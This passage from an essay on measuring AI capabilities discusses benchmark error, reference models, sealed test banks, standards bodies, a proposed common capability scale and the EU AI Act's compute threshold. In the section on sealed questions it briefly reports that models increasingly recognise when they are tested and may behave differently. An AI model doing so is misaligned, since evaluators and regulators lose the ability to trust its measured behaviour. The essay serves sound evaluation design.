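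The 3.5 points need more care, because they depend on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a report of February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on these particular questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of questions like them. Suppose that in the example, half of the squared error comes from the choice of questions and half from a model giving different answers to the same question. The standard errors would be:

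| | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

More attempts at the same questions can make benchmark accuracy as precise as the tester likes, but the error in generalized accuracy can't fall below 2.4 points without more questions, because a different set of 200 might have been harder or easier. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

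The balance between the two kinds of error varies from test to test. In NIST's study of 22 models on three benchmarks, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on a test of whether arguments are logically valid. When given the same question repeatedly, the models answered more consistently on the table test than on the logic test, but their success varied more between different table questions. Repeated attempts would therefore reduce error more on the logic test, and additional questions would reduce it more on the table test.

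When two laboratories test one model on the same 200 questions, the choice of questions affects both scores equally. With identical setups and one attempt per question, the scores in this example would still differ by more than 5 points about 15% of the time. If differences in setup added the 4 points of variation assumed above, the scores would differ by that much about 45% of the time.

Reuel and colleagues also found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups. This is good evidence that published scores often disagree, but the 5% threshold is the same for tests of any size, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Among all combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had differences that large between parties.

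### Possible reference materials

AI laboratories could check their setups with a frozen open-weight model, much as a cook checks a kitchen scale with a 500-gram weight.

Suppose several laboratories test such a model under agreed conditions and assign it a value of 60% on a benchmark. A new laboratory that runs the same model many times and gets 54% has reason to look for a fault in its setup, such as a badly formatted prompt or weights that its software has rounded too coarsely. NAAIMES recommends a looser version of this check, in which testers compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. The comparison is harder when the developer has not published the settings it used.

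The new laboratory should not simply add 6 points to all its results, because a fault may affect its frozen model differently from other models. Freeze-dried samples cause the same problem, a lack of commutability, in blood laboratories. For example, if the laboratory's software cuts off every answer after 10,000 tokens, a frozen model that needs only 3,000 will get the expected score, but a newer model that reasons for 50,000 may fail almost everything. Laboratories would therefore need several reference models, including some that resemble the newest ones.

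A frozen model can't learn questions that leak after its training, so it can remain a stable reference even when newer models have been trained on the test. But it becomes less useful as tests get harder, because laboratories can learn little about the setup from a score near zero. New hardware and software may also run the old weights slightly differently. Closed models make worse references, since their owners can change or withdraw them.

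A *sealed item bank* is a stock of questions that an institution keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It will grade models on data available only through the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), starting with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

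Sealed questions become less secret with use, because testing a closed model usually requires a laboratory to send them to the developer's computers. As models improve, they also come to answer nearly all the questions correctly, so the institution has to keep adding harder ones. It can link the new questions to the old ones by running the same frozen models on both. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and keeping the questions secret does not prevent them from behaving differently as a result.

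Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 19 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, nearly all of which it keeps private. Canada's AI safety institute proposes a compromise in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department (ISED). According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold data that could contaminate future tests or help someone cause harm.

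Laboratories could also publish *item-level results*, a record of how each model did on each question. They can identify each question by a code to avoid revealing it. If two laboratories both report 60% but their results differ on 40 of the 200 questions, item-level results let them investigate a difference that would not show up in the totals.

Results for individual questions can also help identify faulty ones. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, had six models answer every question 20 times and ranked the models by their overall scores. They flagged a question for review if weaker models beat stronger ones on it by more than chance would normally explain. With three different groups of models, they flagged 48 to 58% of the questions in the science test GPQA and 4 to 8% in MATH.

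A flag does not prove that a question is faulty, since a weaker model may have learned a fact that a stronger one has not. The procedure can also flag up to about 5% of sound questions by chance, which could account for most of the flags in MATH. The share of flagged questions also depends on the choice of models, and in the mathematics test GSM8K it ranged from 4% with one family of models to 28% with a mixed group. Published item-level results become less useful when a provider withdraws a model, because nobody can rerun it to check the answers that look wrong.

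### What official guidance leaves open

NIST has published most of the official technical work on these problems. Keller and colleagues list questions that NIST considers unresolved, including how sensitive scores are to the prompt, how to detect test questions in training data, and how to compare or combine results from different evaluations. NIST released draft guidance in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES based its own guidance on this draft. That guidance mostly leaves out agents, which NAAIMES plans to cover next.

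NAAIMES generally recommends that testers record and justify their settings, without prescribing values. Two laboratories could follow its advice and still use different temperatures, token limits and prompts. Good records would let a third laboratory repeat either test, but would not make the two scores comparable. The Royal Society's committee of 1776 went further by specifying the air pressure at which instrument makers should mark the boiling point.

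Another NIST draft, from August 2026, helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes may learn more from a test built around its own notes than from any general score. But its results can't be compared with another hospital's unless the two tests share some tasks or models.

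On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft on measuring *uplift*, the improvement in what people can do when they have AI to help them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 (SI here stands for super intelligence, not the International System of Units). An uplift study compares people who use AI with people who have only the usual resources, such as a search engine:

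uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose 45% of 60 people succeed at a task with AI and 30% of another 60 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is 8.7 points, so the 95% range runs from about −2 to 32. A laboratory testing a model alone can easily rerun it to narrow such a range, but an uplift study needs more people. The definition of its measurand must also specify who the participants are, how much time and training they get, and what the comparison group may use. If the comparison group has an older AI model, the uplift from a new one will probably be smaller than if it has only a search engine.

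## How could the field agree on a scale?

Better procedures would let two laboratories get the same score from a test, but somebody still has to decide which scale the field will use. Electricians made that decision at an international congress, and computer makers made theirs through a consortium. Several organisations could choose a scale for AI, though they differ in their members, their budgets and the governments they answer to.

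### Who could act

In the United States, the obvious candidate is NIST, which already maintains the country's physical standards. According to NIST, its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The centre changed its name again in late 2026, after President Trump issued an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to obey the same order.

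NIST's centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its official page. It is to help industry develop voluntary standards, to sign voluntary agreements with developers and testers, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as skill with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

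NIST also runs a consortium on AI measurement. The original consortium had more than 280 member organisations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Foreign organisations can join the current one after screening. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes six task groups. One will draft standards for testing and another will list the gaps in evaluation methods, but none is assigned to choose a capability scale.

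Britain's national metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), launched a Centre for AI Measurement on 10 November 2026. The government is paying £10.5 million before tax for four years of work, about £2.6 million a year (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Centre for AI Measurement*, contract notice, 2026). The centre will develop ways to define what a test measures and state its uncertainty, help companies try out testing methods, and coordinate the people working on them (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*).

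NAAIMES, the network of government bodies that published the testing guidance of July 2026, began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members have found it easier to agree on principles than on report formats. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty, but the participants did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be.

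The BIPM, which looks after the SI, has an AI task group for scientists from national metrology institutes. The group adopted its terms of reference in February 2025 and met four times between November 2025 and June 2026, according to BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI*. The OECD, whose members are governments, publishes the AI Capability Indicators.

Formal industrial standards come from other bodies. ISO and the IEC, whose members represent national standards organisations, have a joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have a committee, JTC 21, that is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes its own benchmarks.

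### What the existing standards cover

A bakery can have a certified procedure for weighing flour, with trained staff and signed records, in a town where nobody agrees on the kilogram. Most AI standards are of this kind. They help people do the work carefully and describe it consistently, but they don't supply the quantity:

| Kind of standard | Example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | What technical terms mean |
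| Management process | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation should manage its AI systems |
| Test procedure | NAAIMES's guidance (2026) | How to plan, run and record a test |
| Computing speed | MLCommons's MLPerf | How fast a computer trains or runs a given model |
| General capability scale | None | How capable a model is |

NAAIMES explicitly leaves the interpretation of results outside its guidance, and a capability scale is largely a rule for interpreting results. The OECD's beta indicators come closest to an official scale.

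A US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to define a "covered frontier model", according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026). The benchmark may be good enough for the agencies that use it, but because it is classified, outsiders can't check its values or adopt it.

### Calls for agreement

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for research on AI safety. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote up the result in *The Singapore Consensus*. Contributors included people from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and Japanese AI institutes. None took part on behalf of their employers.

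In a section on metrology, Song and colleagues write that current measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They argue that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Suppose a law imposes duties on models that score above 150 on some index, and laboratories can measure a model to within 6 points. A cautious regulator has to treat every model measured at 144 or more as possibly subject to those duties. If laboratories could measure to within 3 points, the regulator could raise that cutoff to 147. On Epoch AI's index, where record-setting models gain about 14 points a year, a 3-point difference represents about eleven weeks of progress.

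Song and colleagues also argue that rivals can gain from sharing some kinds of safety work, as Boeing and Airbus do. They give carefully defined risk thresholds as an example. Rivals can share a threshold only if they can measure on the same scale, which is a reason to want a common scale. The Consensus calls for research on measurement but does not propose a particular scale.

The ADeLe Team hopes that its system will become a standard framework for research, policy and security audits, and asks other researchers to help define new versions of its demand levels instead of creating their own. It objects that statistical methods can find only those abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model in a study can spell, or none can, spelling explains none of the differences between their scores, and the analysis will not detect it. If later models differ in spelling, the analysis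 will produce a different set of factors. This is a good reason to choose the abilities before looking at the scores, but it doesn't show that ADeLe's 18 are the right ones.

Before ADeLe, time horizons or Epoch AI's index appeared, the OECD considered what measures of AI policymakers would need. Staneva, in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, compares them to economic indicators such as inflation and unemployment. The measures should be valid, reliable and fair to different AI systems. Non-experts should be able to understand them, which the OECD takes to mean 5 to 10 measures, each with a few levels described in words. They should also cover the main abilities and compare AI with people, and an institution with an established process should publish them regularly.

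None of the current proposals meets all these criteria. ADeLe has too many scales for a non-expert to follow unless someone combines them. Epoch AI's index is a single number with no described levels and no comparison with people. A time horizon is easy to explain and refers to human work, but the best evidence for it comes from software tasks. The OECD designed its indicators to meet these criteria, but their weak point is reliability.

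### Agreeing on a purpose and a measurand

An early OECD study shows why the definition has to come first. In 2021 the organisers asked experts whether AI could answer the numeracy questions in a test for adults, and the experts disagreed strongly. Staneva explains that some had imagined one system that must handle every kind of question, including tables, graphs and pictures, and others a separate system for each kind. They were rating different things, so more ratings could not have settled the disagreement. In 2022 the OECD rewrote the instructions and tried again with four specialists.

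Security agencies and employers also need different rules for counting attempts, so a committee that tried to serve both with one number would probably satisfy neither.

Starting with one ability and one decision would be easier. Cybersecurity is a promising choice because governments already want thresholds for it and several NAAIMES members have tested models on it together. The committee might define the measurand as the chance that a model solves a security problem of a stated kind at least once in ten attempts, with its safeguards off, a standard set of tools and $100 of computing per attempt. People could dispute every part of this definition, but it would give them a common proposal to discuss.

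### Adopting a provisional scale

Once the committee has a definition, it could adopt a scale that is good enough to use and call it provisional. If it waited for a complete theory of capability, developers would go on setting their own thresholds. Using a scale also reveals its faults, as happened with early thermometers.

For a single ability, the committee could estimate the difficulty of each task from models' results, as PISA does with students' results. It could then describe what models at several points on the scale can usually do, as PISA does for its proficiency levels. An official could use these descriptions without understanding the statistics. Such a scale would rank models and predict their odds of success on similar tasks, without requiring anyone to assume that equal steps represent equal amounts of ability.

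The main objection is that a poor scale could become permanent. Once laws, contracts and years of charts depend on a number, people will resist replacing it even if they know it is flawed. Americans, for example, still use Fahrenheit. The first standard coils for the ohm were about 1% off, but the error did little harm because it could be corrected. An AI scale might have a worse fault that no conversion formula could correct, such as giving high scores for the wrong ability.

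The committee could limit the damage by keeping models' full answers as well as their scores. Seismologists could work out the seismic moment of the 1960 Chilean earthquake years later because a station in Pasadena had kept its recording. With the original answers, researchers could regrade old models on a better scale, at least for the tasks those models had attempted. The committee could also have the first version of the scale expire after two years unless members voted to renew it, so that its supporters would have to defend it with evidence.

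### Fixing the reference points

To keep the scale's values from shifting with each update, the committee could assign permanent values to a few frozen open-weight models.

MLCommons already does something similar for safety. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, measures how often a model gives a harmful answer and compares that rate with the rate for a reference system built from openly available models. A model gets "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Very Good" if it is less than 0.5 times the reference rate.

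Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and a new model to 0.8%. The new model's rate is 0.4 times the reference rate, so its grade is "Very Good". If MLCommons later chose a safer reference with a rate of 1%, the ratio would rise to 0.8 and the same model would get only "Good". The committee would therefore have to test the old and new reference models side by side before each change and publish how to convert old values to new ones.

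### Running comparisons between laboratories

Three government institutes tried a small comparison in late 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same benchmarks. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gives these results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

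| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The first results for GSM8K were more than 6 points apart, although the American and Singaporean institutes had used the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the difference to how their software extracted each final answer and to its limit on answer length. Singapore's figure then rose by 6.3 points. The remaining 1.6-point gap between Britain and the United States is larger than the sum of their stated uncertainties (0.6 and 0.5).

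Debugging could not have removed the differences on SQuAD 2.0, because the three institutes tested the model under different conditions. The American team told the model to reason in steps and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic ones.

Singapore changed its figure after seeing the others' results. In a key comparison of resistors or weights, laboratories normally report before they see one another's values, because a laboratory that knows the expected answer tends to look for mistakes only when its own result differs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested registering the experimental plan in advance, which would help reduce this bias. Regular comparisons would also show which laboratories can reliably test a new kind of model.

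### Revising the scale quickly enough

Standards bodies work so slowly that a committee could approve a scale for models that nobody uses any more. The network that became NAAIMES started in November 2024 and finished its first guidance in July 2026, 20 months later. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow 32-fold in that time. The European Commission originally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act by the end of April 2025, but their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline.

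Statistical offices have a similar problem with consumer prices, because what people buy keeps changing. They rarely change the definition of the price index, but their staff regularly replace goods in the basket, link the new basket to the old one and publish a figure every month. An AI scale could work the same way. Governments would approve the definition every few years, and a small technical group would replace tasks and reference models every few months under published rules.

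Those rules should require a version number on every result, a period in which laboratories run the old and new versions together, and a published uncertainty for the conversion between them. A law could cite the conversion along with its threshold. If version 2 placed the same models 3 points higher, a legal threshold of 150 would then become 153 without another vote.

NIST hopes to save time at the start of the process. Its consortium will write "zero drafts", which are preliminary standards as complete as the group can make them, and give them to the formal standards bodies. NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume in earnest in August 2026.

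None of this helps if models can do the hardest tasks before anyone has written harder ones. METR has already had this problem with its time horizon. The technical group would need a stock of tasks that current models can't do, and experts would have to write many of them without knowing which ones would be difficult for the next models.

### Choosing a custodian that rivals trust

Whoever maintains the scale would hold secret questions worth a great deal to developers, and would publish values that affect their sales. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the leading AI companies would fund. It would test models that they volunteer, up to 30 days before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Taylor, who helped set up NIST's AI centre and now runs an AI company, objects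 that this would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

The objection is strong if the companies also choose the questions or decide which results to publish, but weaker if they only pay. Brokers fund FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. AI companies could likewise pay a compulsory fee to a body whose staff and tests they don't control. If testing were voluntary, a company could still withhold the model it was most worried about.

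Taylor's own plan also brings evaluators close to the companies. Taylor regrets that NIST did not place teams inside and alongside the leading AI companies in 2023, and wants Congress to fund them now. Embedded evaluators would see much more than outsiders, but they would rely on the daily cooperation of the people whose models they judge. They could look for faults during development, and a separate laboratory could assign the official value.

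National rivalry may be harder to manage. CAISSI's duties include assessing the systems of American adversaries and working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI means super intelligence. Chinese developers have little reason to trust a scale maintained under that instruction, and American developers would have similar doubts about one maintained by a Chinese institution. NAAIMES does not include China.

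The BIPM has an advantage here, because the United States and China both belong to the treaty behind it. *FORUM-MD ad hoc Task Group on Secure and Trustworthy AI*, an earlier list of the members of the BIPM's AI task group, includes NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology. A task group that meets a few times a year can't test AI models. But the BIPM could coordinate comparisons and publish the agreed values while national laboratories did the testing, much as it does for physical units.

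The laboratories would not even have to show each other their questions. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each write a secret test of the same ability. Both run it on two frozen reference models and on a new open-weight model:

| | American test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 40% | 30% |
| Reference model B | 60% | 50% |
| New model | 75% | 67% |

The Chinese test is harder, so the percentages differ. In logits, the new model scores 0.69 above reference model B on the American test and 0.71 above it on the Chinese one. The two laboratories agree closely, though neither has seen the other's questions. If one had found 0.7 and the other 1.5, they would have reason to ask whether the tests measured the same ability. The method assumes that both tests separate strong and weak models about equally sharply, which the laboratories could check by testing more reference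 models.

Open-weight models make such an exercise practical. According to NIST, CAISSI, under its earlier name, assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. A Chinese laboratory could test the same models. Closed American models would be harder to include, because their owners would have to let a Chinese laboratory run its secret questions on the models.

### Getting users to require it

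Developers can ignore a scale that no customer or regulator asks for. Taylor considers government purchasing the fastest way to change this. Federal agencies could require sellers to show what they tested, how they tested it and with what uncertainty. Taylor cites FIPS 140, a standard for encryption products, as a precedent. NIST has run a programme to validate products against it since 1995, and federal demand helped create a market for validated products. CAISSI's predecessor also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support AI evaluation during purchasing.

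Congress could make the work more permanent. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill whose title begins *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (US Senate, 2026).

The more a score is worth, the harder developers will train to raise it. As with blood tests and SPEC's programs, that training helps users only if the test's tasks closely resemble the work they need done.

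Taylor wants NIST to publish a public tier of evaluations. To people who fear that this would show adversaries what to evade, Taylor replies that cryptographers publish their algorithms, and that people trust the standards because experts can examine them openly. This comparison supports publishing the methods but not the questions. A published encryption algorithm stays secure because each user has a secret key, whereas a published question loses much of its value once a developer trains on it. The custodian could publish its methods and withhold its questions, as the Canadian institute does, and release each question after retiring it.

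Song and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement in which testers can't see inside a model and developers can't see which tests the evaluators are running, but the engineering is unfinished. Meanwhile, the custodian could look for signs of training on the test questions by comparing scores on retired and fresh ones. Suppose frozen models from before the questions were published score the same on both sets, but a new model scores 80% on the retired set and 65% on the fresh one. The new model's developer has then probably trained on the retired questions or close copies of them. The official value should come from the fresh set.

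### The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act

European lawmakers needed a threshold before any capability scale was ready. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition is norm-referenced, like IQ, so an older model could fall out of the category as the best models improve, even if it hasn't changed.

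The Act therefore adds a test that is easier to apply. As adopted, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. A developer can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the institutes' 2024 comparison, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

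Training compute has almost all the useful properties that capability scores lack. It has a true zero, and 2 × 10²⁵ operations are exactly twice as many as 10²⁵. Developers know the approximate figure before they finish training, and they can't lower it by making the model perform badly on a test. A regulator can check it against records of the computers used.

A given amount of training compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability, because training becomes more efficient over time. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in one year would take about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later, far below the threshold. Training compute also omits the computing a model uses to reason before it answers.

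The Act allows for some of these problems. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators as technology improves. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for developers already requires evaluations of models in the category to be valid and reproducible. With an agreed scale for cybersecurity, the Commission could also identify a small model that was unusually good at attacking computer systems, even if it took too few operations to train to exceed the threshold.
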